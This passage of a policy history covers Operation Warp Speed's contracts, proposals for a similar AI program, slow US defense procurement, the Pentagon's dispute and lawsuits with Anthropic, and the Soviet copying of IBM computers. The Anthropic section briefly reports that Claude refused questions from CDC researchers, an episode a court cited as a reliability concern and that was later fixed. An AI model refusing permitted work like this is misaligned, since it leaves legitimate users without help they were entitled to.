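A vaccine maker risked developing a vaccine that didn't work, or one that worked but found few buyers because the outbreak had ended or a rival had finished first. Pfizer's contract removed only the risk of having no buyer. The government promised to pay $19.50 a dose, but only after the FDA had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. The government paid the other five companies as they reached milestones, whether or not the FDA later authorized their vaccines, so it also bore part of the cost of failure.

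Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work, before Warp Speed formally began. Under its production contract, Moderna would earn an extra $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The FDA did so six weeks before the deadline, which earned Moderna a bonus of $300 million on the first 100 million doses.

Developing, making and buying the first 600 million doses cost about $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion to the whole effort. About $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion they had committed by the end of 2020 went through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

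### Clearing bottlenecks

Vaccine makers could not get some supplies, even with money, because other factories had already ordered them. One vaccine plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had arrived within a week before the pandemic. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts so that suppliers would fill them first, and by the following March most of the companies told GAO that shortages were not holding up production. The ratings had a downside, as they did in the Manhattan Project. Officials reported that makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, were starting to lose out, though the health department blamed worldwide demand more than the ratings.

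Federal agencies also dealt with particular delays. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw seven agreements to expand production, including production of glass vials. The State Department sped up visas for technicians who had to install foreign equipment, and customs officials sped up clearance of the equipment. The Defense Department lent 16 people to two factories as quality-control staff.

This help didn't give the government much power over the companies. The five that took development money let officials into their factories, but Pfizer did not. The government had no general right to the vaccine formulas. If one of the five stopped making its vaccine or went bankrupt, it had to license the formula so that someone else could make doses for the government. It didn't have to do so if it had quality problems or raised its price in a later contract. Warp Speed relied on contracts, the weakest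 form of government control, and they were enough because the companies wanted to make vaccines anyway.

### What the program inherited

The two fastest vaccines were designed before Warp Speed began, so the program could speed up only the later work. The Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. After years of studying the spike proteins of related coronaviruses, government and university scientists knew by 2017 how to hold such a protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before officials announced Warp Speed, and BioNTech began its first human trial in April.

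The virus itself shortened the trials. A phase 3 trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a dummy injection, and it has to run until enough of them fall ill to allow a comparison. Roughly,

expected cases without the vaccine = people given the dummy injection × weekly chance of falling ill × weeks

With half the infection rate, the same trial would take about twice as long. Pfizer's trial began in late July 2020 with a target of up to 30,000 volunteers, which the company later raised to about 44,000. Infections in the United States surged that autumn. By mid-November 170 volunteers had fallen ill, 162 of whom had received the dummy injection and 8 the vaccine. As the two groups were about equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was

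1 − (8 ÷ 162) = 95%

Pfizer is the best available check on what the government's development money added, because it went without. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, turned the money down to spare his scientists the bureaucracy, and Pfizer still finished a week before Moderna. A rich company evidently didn't need the US government to pay for its trials. But Pfizer still had a guaranteed American buyer, priority ratings for its supplies, and a partner that the German government supported with up to €375 million. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and officials told GAO that the milestone payments helped its cash flow. Without Warp Speed, the first vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time, but there would have been fewer vaccines and far fewer doses in the spring of 2021.

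### Slow delivery and spoiled doses

In November 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, said 40 million doses would be available by the end of the year. Officials later cut the goal to 20 million. By 31 December they had distributed around 14 million, and fewer than 3 million people had received a shot, according to the watchdog group American Oversight.

Poor local planning was part of the problem. Some health departments and clinics did not take part in the federal planning exercises and did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Before the first shots, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had announced only $200 million to help states and cities prepare. It announced another $140 million on 15 December, the day after vaccination began. Warp Speed had made clinics, rather than factories, the main limit on the pace of vaccination, but officials had spent very little on them.

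The companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021, then 24 million a week until late March.

The worst manufacturing failure happened in Baltimore, where Emergent BioSolutions was making the active ingredients of both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines in one plant. In March 2021 it emerged that a batch of Janssen's vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses, contained material from AstraZeneca's. The batch never reached patients because the FDA had not yet cleared the plant to supply the public. Emergent had been unable to hire enough quality-control staff, and the Defense Department had already extended the stay of the people it had lent. Production stopped in April and resumed at the end of July. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

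### How the FDA held its standard

In June 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers that a vaccine should prevent disease in at least half of the people who received it. That October it added that companies seeking emergency authorization should follow half or more of their trial volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. The FDA published this guidance even though White House officials had held it up and President Trump complained that it made a vaccine before the November election less likely. Nine drug companies had already promised not to seek authorization without good phase 3 results, so a weaker standard might not have led to an earlier application.

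This was still less evidence than the FDA normally wants. For a full license, companies typically submit at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial. The FDA justified the shorter period by saying that most side effects appear within six weeks. The trials continued after authorization, and the companies still had to apply for full licenses.

One vaccine's rare side effect was discovered only after the public began receiving it. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six people developed a rare and severe type of blood clot. By then Americans had received nearly 7 million doses of it. The trial's shorter follow-up was not to blame, because a trial with tens of thousands of people would probably miss a side effect that rare even if it ran for years.

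The government could safely spend billions on speed because it sped up everything around the trial and left a separate agency to judge the trial itself. A vaccine that failed would have cost the program money but would not have reached the public.

### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed copying the program in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), with the goal of building an AI system that could make ten years of progress in AI research in one year. He wanted the government to set the definitions and tests for such a system, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, protect the companies from spies, and pay for a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. He was certain that this would produce the system within a year. The government did not set up such a program, so his forecast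 is untested.

Other groups have asked for single pieces of the Warp Speed toolkit. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) asks Congress to make other transaction agreements available across the government. In a letter that May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged congressional leaders to see "strategic compute" as a matter of national security.

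Paying in advance would do less for AI than it did for vaccines, because AI companies already take the risks that Warp Speed had to pay vaccine makers to take. They build data centers before they know how good their next models will be, and they start on a new model while testing the last one. Investors pay for most of this. Technology investment accounted for more than a third of US economic growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to an ING report cited in Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*. Government money would often replace private money rather than add to it.

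That would change if investors lost confidence. A government promise to buy computing power could then keep construction going, much as the government's order from Pfizer guaranteed a market for its vaccine. Critics would call this a bailout. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists support the industry already gets, including tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft.

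An advance purchase also needs a test that determines when the buyer pays. Pfizer's contract could use FDA authorization, which depended on counting the sick people in two groups. Laye's tenfold gain in research speed has no comparable measure. Safety tests are weaker still. Schmidt Sciences, which funds research on the subject, says scientists do not yet understand what makes AI systems trustworthy and have limited ability to predict how they will behave in new conditions. The Defense Department, a likely buyer, has no standardized and comprehensive safety benchmarks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government slow the riskiest work once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, but someone still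 has to specify that threshold.

The United States also has no AI regulator with the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. The June 2026 executive order set up a federal review of powerful models, but broader federal rules were still only proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines one that OpenAI published the day after the order, in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill. In September, Trump promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). Without an independent regulator, the officials in charge of finishing an AI system quickly might also decide whether it is safe to use.

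A Warp Speed for AI would also have less time to save, because AI has no regulator. Vaccine makers could do other work during the long waits between steps, but AI companies can release a model soon after they finish it. AI companies do have to wait for chips and electricity, so the tools most likely to speed up AI are priority ratings and officials who clear bottlenecks.

Advance payment suits some safety work better than it suits frontier models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues for federal spending on protections that the market would not provide, such as using AI to rewrite the software behind critical infrastructure before AI hackers can attack it. The government could commit to buying the new software but withhold payment until independent testers had tried to break into it. Existing funds for safety research are small by Warp Speed's standards. The UK AI Security Institute's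 Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has just over $36 million, according to GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development*. Moderna alone received about twelve times as much for development in April 2020.

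## Why does the US government buy software and computing so slowly?

Operation Warp Speed avoided many of the rules that make ordinary federal purchases slow. Weapons are the extreme case, with the Defense Department's costliest programs now taking an average of just over 12 years to deliver a first usable version, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). A frontier developer's best model is usually out of date within a year. So a national project that bought its chips, buildings and software in the Pentagon's usual way would probably fall behind private developers, unless it could skip some steps.

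### From need to use

To buy something, an office must first write down what it needs as a requirement and then find the money, but most of each year's budget is already assigned. *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (Hart, 2026) estimates that only about $100 billion of the Pentagon's $490 billion in contract spending in fiscal 2025 was open to new purchases. The rest went to renewals, maintenance and other continuing work. The estimate is rough, because Hart identified new purchases partly by searching contract descriptions for words such as "sustainment". She also works for Palantir, a software company that would gain if the Pentagon bought more commercial products. But even if the true share is twice as large, an office that finds a good new product in the middle of the year may have no money to buy it.

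Once the money is available, contracting officers plan the purchase and issue a solicitation, which describes what the government wants and invites companies to make offers. They evaluate the offers, often negotiate with the bidders, and sign a contract. By law, they are supposed to get a good price quickly, but also to promote competition, give small businesses a chance and keep the process open to scrutiny, all of which take time.

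GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from solicitation to signature for defense contracts and orders worth more than $250,000. The table gives the median number of days.

| Value of contract or order | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $50 million | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| $50 million or more | 185 | 223 | 250 | 255 |

The Pentagon got faster at small purchases and slower at large ones. The overall median wait still fell from 41 days to 32 because small purchases are far more common. These figures leave out the planning before a solicitation, and the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are. When GAO examined 129 weapon-related contracts in 2018, the wait ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

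The kind of contract matters too. A definitive contract covers one purchase and took a median of 97 days, Federal News Network reports from the same GAO study. An indefinite delivery contract sets general terms first and lets the agency place orders later. It took 179 days to set up, but orders took only 21. Suppose an agency needs ten purchases of computing equipment, one after another:

- ten definitive contracts: 10 × 97 = 970 days of waiting
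- one indefinite delivery contract with ten orders: 179 + (10 × 21) = 389 days

The second method takes less total time by the third purchase. Very large orders probably take longer than the median, but a project that expected to buy chips repeatedly could save time by settling the terms once.

A losing bidder can protest the award by asking for a formal review of the decision. Hart argues that the threat of protests and audits leads officials to value paperwork over results, because they don't get into trouble for a purchase that was slow but well documented.

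A company also needs a security approval, called a facility clearance, to supply AI for classified projects. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 Anthropic's model Claude received approval to handle sensitive but unclassified data on government cloud systems, and the company's contract with the Pentagon followed in July.

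Officials could use Claude without waiting for all this. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of existing suppliers. Buying through an approved middleman is one of the quickest ways around the cycle.

At the recent pace, AI time horizons would double more than four times in 18 months. The clearance covers the company, so Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the vetting for every model. But Anthropic can't update a finished model like ordinary software. It trains a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. If a developer released a new model every four months and approval took three, government users would be one model behind three-quarters of the time.

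### Requirements that age

GAO attributes the 12-year average mainly to the Pentagon's linear process for developing weapons. Officials fix the requirements, cost and schedule before design begins, then judge the program by how closely it follows the plan. The companies that GAO studied as good examples work in cycles. They build a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to be useful, then improve it with users' help.

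Of the 75 major programs in GAO's 2026 review, 43 had delivered a first operational capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 had not yet delivered one and expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 had no date to report or kept it classified. GAO expects the average to rise further because several programs have postponed important tests without changing their final delivery dates.

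OCX, the ground system that the Air Force ordered to control its newer GPS satellites, is a better guide to how long software should take than submarines or missiles are. It spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion. In 2019 GAO found that the program was not acting on user feedback, so the list of unresolved problems kept growing. In late 2025 the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended canceling it.

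Fixed requirements would suit frontier AI even less than satellite software. Nobody can specify two years in advance what a new model will be able to do, and a goal that looked ambitious when GPT-5 came out could have been easy by the time GPT-6 Astra arrived 13 months later. The managers of a national project would need permission to change its goals as they learned more, which Groves had and the OCX managers largely lacked.

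### Attempts to buy faster

The government has created several ways to bypass its own rules. One is the other transaction agreement, which Warp Speed used for most of its early spending. Another is the middle tier of acquisition, a set of procedures for building prototypes or fielding new equipment within five years. The Pentagon is putting at least $49 billion into 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programs.

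The middle tier has worked best for technology that was nearly ready. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter jet, entered it with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered with immature technology, and many of them struggled to produce anything troops could use. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the program joined.

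GAO therefore wants programs to mature new technology separately before they start on the fast route. This advice is sensible for vehicles but would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Developers know the training process from earlier large models, but they can't show that the next model's abilities are mature until they have trained it.

The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020, suits software better. Programs that use it write short requirements documents instead of long ones, and developers are meant to agree with users on what to build next. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred method for all software in weapon systems. In the memo ordering the change, he acknowledged that the department had struggled to move away from a process designed for hardware.

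In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its acquisition rules for speed and told agencies across the government to look for commercial products before commissioning their own. In November the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, under which it would manage related programs together instead of one by one. The strategy also raised the idea of a new route for combining commercial products into working combat systems within 24 months of a request. That would be very fast for weapons, but at the recent pace AI's time horizon would double six times in those 24 months.

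Congress added its own reforms in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to Hart, one provision essentially requires the secretary to approve every purchase of a non-commercial product. An executive order in April 2026 then made fixed-price contracts the default. Both changes help an agency that wants an existing product at a known price, but they could hinder a crash program, which may need cost-plus contracts like the ones Groves used.

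There is little sign so far that these reforms have made purchases faster. Hart found that commercial products made up 19% of defense contract spending in fiscal 2025, within the 16–20% range seen every year since 2012 except two pandemic years. Of the purchases officials reviewed under the April 2025 order, 61% were non-commercial, and reviewers rejected fewer than 1% of the requests to proceed with them. But her data end in September 2025, before the November strategy, and they track spending rather than how long purchases took. GAO's 12-year average mostly reflects programs that began long before the reforms, and its figures on contract awards stop in 2022.

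Staffing problems and new rules for buying AI may also add to delays. Most of the weapon programs that answered GAO's questions reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not filling the jobs of people who had left. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, began applying a data-protection clause to contracts that involve large language models, according to the law firm Covington.

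### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even a fast purchase gives the government only what the seller agrees to sell. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

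Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use. The Pentagon objected in principle to a supplier setting limits. In January 2026 Hegseth had instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national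 security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. He never invoked the Defense Production Act.

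The government moved much faster to remove Claude than it had to approve it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. The National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy it, according to news reports in the court file.

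Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), by early April a judge in California had blocked the wider government ban, but the federal appeals court in Washington had declined to pause the Pentagon's other designation. The split rulings left Anthropic unable to sign new defense contracts, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May.

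The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. It also held that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that the Pentagon had no evidence Anthropic would sabotage anything.

On 25 September the appeals court ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court decided that this law doesn't require bad intent and that a reasonable fear of Claude failing during an operation was enough. The judges pointed out that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The California court had interpreted this episode differently. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version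 of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risk and disruption, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

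How much access the Pentagon has lost depends on how good the substitutes are. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former officials worried that the designation would scare AI companies away from defense work. The other vendors and OpenAI's deal are some evidence against that. But the officials have a stronger case when they cite the Pentagon's interest in Mythos. If OpenAI's models had been just as good for every purpose, the government would have had little reason to seek out a company it had just banned.

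The ban did not noticeably slow Anthropic's research, since the company announced Mythos less than six weeks later. The threatened use of the Defense Production Act would not have sped up the research either, because Hegseth wanted an existing product on different terms.

### Which rules would bind a national project?

Procurement rules govern what the government buys from outsiders. If the government owned a frontier developer, its managers could start work on a new model without seeking bids. If a merged project kept its staff on company payrolls, the government would need contracts with the companies, but it could sign those once and direct the work through orders.

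The project would still buy chips, electrical equipment and construction from outside, and waiting for those purchases could easily hold up the whole effort. In 2022, the median new contract worth $50 million or more took 255 days from solicitation to award, long enough for AI time horizons to double twice at the recent pace. GAO found that the delays had grown for large competitive awards, so buying from a single supplier might be quicker. If the project took over the companies' existing chip orders, it would have equipment on the way from the first day, and procurement delays would slow its expansion rather than its start.

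Security approval for government use has much less effect on the pace of research, because a developer can train its next model while the Army waits for permission to run the current one. Approval would slow research only if the project moved its training onto classified systems. Officials would then have to approve the machines and software that researchers use every day, as well as clear the researchers themselves.

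Congress can waive most of the purchasing rules, and has done so before. The Pentagon normally classes a program as major if it expects to spend more than $1 billion on research and development, a threshold that any national AI project would pass almost immediately. But Congress has excluded middle-tier programs from that category by law, whatever they cost, and it could exclude an AI project too. It could also let the project use other transaction agreements for everything, and provide several years of funding up front.

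Other rules come from the Pentagon itself. One of its instructions requires every acquisition program, even on the fast routes, to go through repeated cybersecurity tests, including simulated attacks. A defense secretary could exempt a national project without asking Congress, but skipping the tests would make little sense because foreign spies would have more reason to attack this project than almost any other.

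A special office with these exemptions could probably buy equipment about as quickly as a private company, and a priority rating would put its orders ahead of a company's. But the office would still be subject to the Constitution. Anthropic's lawsuits over a purchasing dispute had lasted about eight months by late November without a final ruling. If the government tried to take over developers against their will, the owners would have at least as much reason to sue, because they would have far more at stake. A judge could freeze the takeover during the case, as the California judge froze the ban on Claude. The project would avoid that delay if companies joined willingly, as the vaccine makers did.

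## Why did the Soviet Union copy IBM computers, and what did that cost?

The Soviet state owned every computer design bureau and factory. In the late 1960s, officials used that control to decide that the Soviet bloc's main family of computers would run programs written for the System/360, which the American company IBM had begun producing in 1965. The first Soviet versions went into production in 1972. The Soviet Union was falling behind in computing before it copied anything, though critics blame the decision to copy IBM for its backwardness.

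### Soviet computing before the decision

The Soviet Union started well in computing. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev began work on the MESM in 1948 and ran its first programs in 1951. According to Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the MESM was the first electronic computer in continental Europe to hold its program in memory, and it came only two years after the first computer of this kind, Britain's EDSAC.

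Lebedev later led the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering in Moscow, which designed the BESM-6. A state commission accepted the machine in 1967. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in regular Soviet production. But the BESM-6 was much less powerful than the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64, and its slow memory and unreliable tapes and printers limited it further. Soviet factories had built just over 150 BESM-6s by 1977.

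Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientists and engineers. American companies found a far bigger market in data processing, such as keeping accounts and tracking stock. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor, which the military and important factories used, in about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

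State ownership had not produced common standards either. By the late 1960s, 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than 30 plants were making them. The Ministry of the Radio Industry ran most of these, but the ministry for industrial instruments had its own computer family. The BESM-6 stored each character in six bits and the popular Minsk-32 used seven, so the two could not easily exchange data. Customers had to repair their own computers, and over the years they changed the hardware so much that two centers with the same model often couldn't share programs.

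Most Soviet programs before the 1970s were written in machine language, the numerical code for a particular processor, so they were of little use on any other design. In 1969 the mathematician A.A. Dorodnitsyn, who led the government's commission on computing, told officials that the country's stock of software was roughly where America's had been in 1960.

### The choice of System/360

The System/360 was a family of computers of different sizes that shared one architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. A customer who outgrew a small model could buy a larger one without rewriting programs. The closest Soviet equivalent was the Ural family, which B.I. Rameev designed in Penza. Its models were only partly compatible, and the factory probably made fewer than 1,000 of them.

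In 1966 the radio ministry asked Lebedev's institute to plan a better family of computers, called Ryad ("row"). The institute doubted IBM's approach and had its own computers to finish, so the ministry concluded that the institute wasn't interested. In January 1967 Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's architecture so that the new computers could run IBM's software. The ministry gave the job to V.K. Levin's team at another Moscow bureau, with six months to produce a plan. Officials may have settled on IBM even earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that about ten years before, a senior member of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to imitate the System/360.

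The officials could have developed a Soviet architecture instead. Lebedev's and Rameev's institutes both believed that their own designs had plenty of room for improvement. Levin objects in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that Soviet designers had too little shared experience to agree on an architecture. He adds that nobody in the country was seriously attempting the operating systems and programming tools that a new family of computers would need.

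The Soviet Union could also have worked with a foreign partner. M.K. Sulim, who ran computer production at the radio ministry, first hoped for French help, but the French made no workable proposal. In the summer of 1969 Rameev, by then deputy chief designer of the new family, suggested the System 4 from the British firm ICL or a similar computer from Siemens in West Germany. Some of these machines were already in the Soviet Union, and the companies were willing to help build more. Sulim supported him. An editor's note in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* lists Lebedev among those who wanted a European partnership.

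Rameev's opponents included M.R. Shura-Bura, a leading programmer at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, and V.V. Przhijalkovskiy, a computer designer in Minsk who later ran the whole program. They argued that IBM's system was better developed and had more software. IBM's manuals were also easy to get, and Soviet bookshops already sold some in translation. Shura-Bura's institute had found that System/360 programs needed only one-third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet computers such as the BESM-6. The opponents also pointed out that East Germany was already building an IBM-compatible computer and that the allied countries had accepted IBM's architecture in January 1969.

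In December 1969 the radio minister, V.D. Kalmykov, and senior scientists confirmed the choice of IBM. Rameev and Sulim left the project.

Levin plays down the dispute. The British and German computers followed an American design from RCA, which had adopted the System/360 architecture, so both sides were choosing a design close to IBM's. The practical difference was that ICL and Siemens could sell a license and send engineers, while the American embargo stopped IBM from doing either. But the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency for a license in time.

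### What the Unified System delivered

The Soviet Union and its allies named their family of computers the Unified System, or ES. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called it "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. Goodman clarified a year later that the engineers had built different hardware that executed the same instructions, rather than copying IBM's circuits part by part.

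The program involved about 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at some 70 plants in six countries. The table compares the first IBM-compatible models with Levin's 1967 plan. Speeds are in operations per second.

| Model | Where designed | Design completed | Planned speed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 1971 | 10,000–20,000 | 20,000 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 1972 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
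| ES-1040 | East Germany | 1973 | Not in plan | 250,000 |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | 1973 | 500,000 | 450,000 |

Levin's team had expected the model that ran 500,000 operations per second to match the BESM-6. So the fastest of the first ES computers was at best about as fast as a Soviet machine that had passed its state tests six years earlier. An even larger model, the ES-1060, did not go into production until 1977.

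The factories may have made only a third as many computers as the plan for 1971–75 required. By 1979 several thousand ES computers were in use, but IBM had already built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970. Many ES computers also worked badly. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), some ES-1050s barely ran or did not run at all for long periods after installation. Their circuits ran very hot, and their circuit boards had twelve layers when American designers typically used no more than four. Fires were also reported at centers with smaller ES models.

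Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 computer stood for three years in a room without air conditioning and kept overheating. The institute used its equipment for three hours a day instead of the official norm of fifteen.

How far did the Soviet Union fall behind? The dates below come from Goodman and the CIA.

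| Technology | First in the West | Soviet bloc | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a stored program | 1949 | 1951 | 2 |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 | 1964 | 6 |
| System/360 type in production | 1965 | 1972 | 7 |
| System/370 type in production | 1970–71 | About 1979 | 8–9 |

Most of the gap had opened by 1964, when Soviet designers were still choosing their own architectures, and copying IBM did not close it. In 1980 the CIA expected the computers in use in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. In a later report, *Soviet Computer Technology*, the CIA estimated that the American lead in late 1984 ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten years in the best magnetic storage.

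### Why the gap kept growing

Copying guaranteed some delay, because Soviet engineers could not start until IBM had announced a product. The Soviet government was also slow to decide. IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964, but the government did not formally order its own version until 30 December 1967, nearly halfway through the eight years between IBM's announcement and the first Soviet production. Once the Soviet bloc had software for the System/360, its next computers had to follow IBM's next family, the System/370.

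But copying can succeed. Japanese companies also built computers with IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful at it. Within the Soviet bloc, results varied by builder. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020 failed.

The planned economy gave factories little reason to improve. Planners judged a computer plant mainly by the number of processors it made, so managers put less effort into printers and disk drives, and even less into repairs. Introducing a new model meant finding new suppliers and retraining workers. A manager who beat this year's quota would probably face a higher one next year. Ordinary customers could not switch to another supplier. The CIA (1985) added that secrecy led institutes to duplicate one another's work, and that designers sometimes had to redesign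 a product because the factory could not make it.

Poor components made these problems worse. Soviet factories tried to reproduce a standard Texas Instruments chip series, but production difficulties forced them to change the circuits. An earlier CIA memo, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, called the idea of following IBM sound and blamed outdated production and testing methods and shortages of good components.

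Western export controls made it harder to buy computers and licenses, but they did not stop every sale. The Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, according to Time's *Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union also owned some IBM computers legally, so it could join IBM's main user group and exchange programs. Soviet travel restrictions stopped many engineers from learning directly from Western colleagues. The export controls probably did the most harm by ruling out a partnership with IBM, whose engineers could have explained what the manuals left out.

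Military oversight also slowed the work. In January 1969 the countries' chief designers agreed to give inspectors from the Soviet defense ministry final control over the ES program. Przhijalkovskiy writes that this made the computers heavier, more expensive and slower to develop, though he grants that it probably improved reliability. The ministry bought no more than a fifth of the computers, so civilian customers paid for military standards they didn't need.

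Weak incentives and poor components seem to explain more than the choice of IBM, because both would have held back a Soviet design too.

### The network that ministries blocked

Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, had a much more ambitious plan for computing. From 1962 he worked on a national network, later known as OGAS, that would gather data from across the economy and help central planners manage it. The planners were struggling to assign a production quota to every enterprise and distribute the output while they kept revising the plan (Gerovitch, 2008).

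The leadership refused to fund the OGAS network in 1970. The following year the Communist Party's congress approved only additional local management systems, which left each ministry in charge of its own computers. The historian Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that rival ministries blocked OGAS to protect their own power. The finance ministry and the central statistical agency competed for control of it, and other officials were reluctant to let outsiders see their figures.

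Goodman's account of Soviet management supports this. Enterprises relied on unofficial deals to get supplies, and accurate computer records would have given auditors evidence of them. But Glushkov's network would have been hard to build even with the ministries' support. The country's computers were incompatible with one another in 1970, and its telecommunications were still especially backward at the end of the decade.

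OGAS shows that full state ownership doesn't make everyone follow one plan. The decision to copy IBM went through because one ministry controlled most of the computer industry and could impose it, but OGAS required many ministries to give something up.

### Was copying IBM a mistake?

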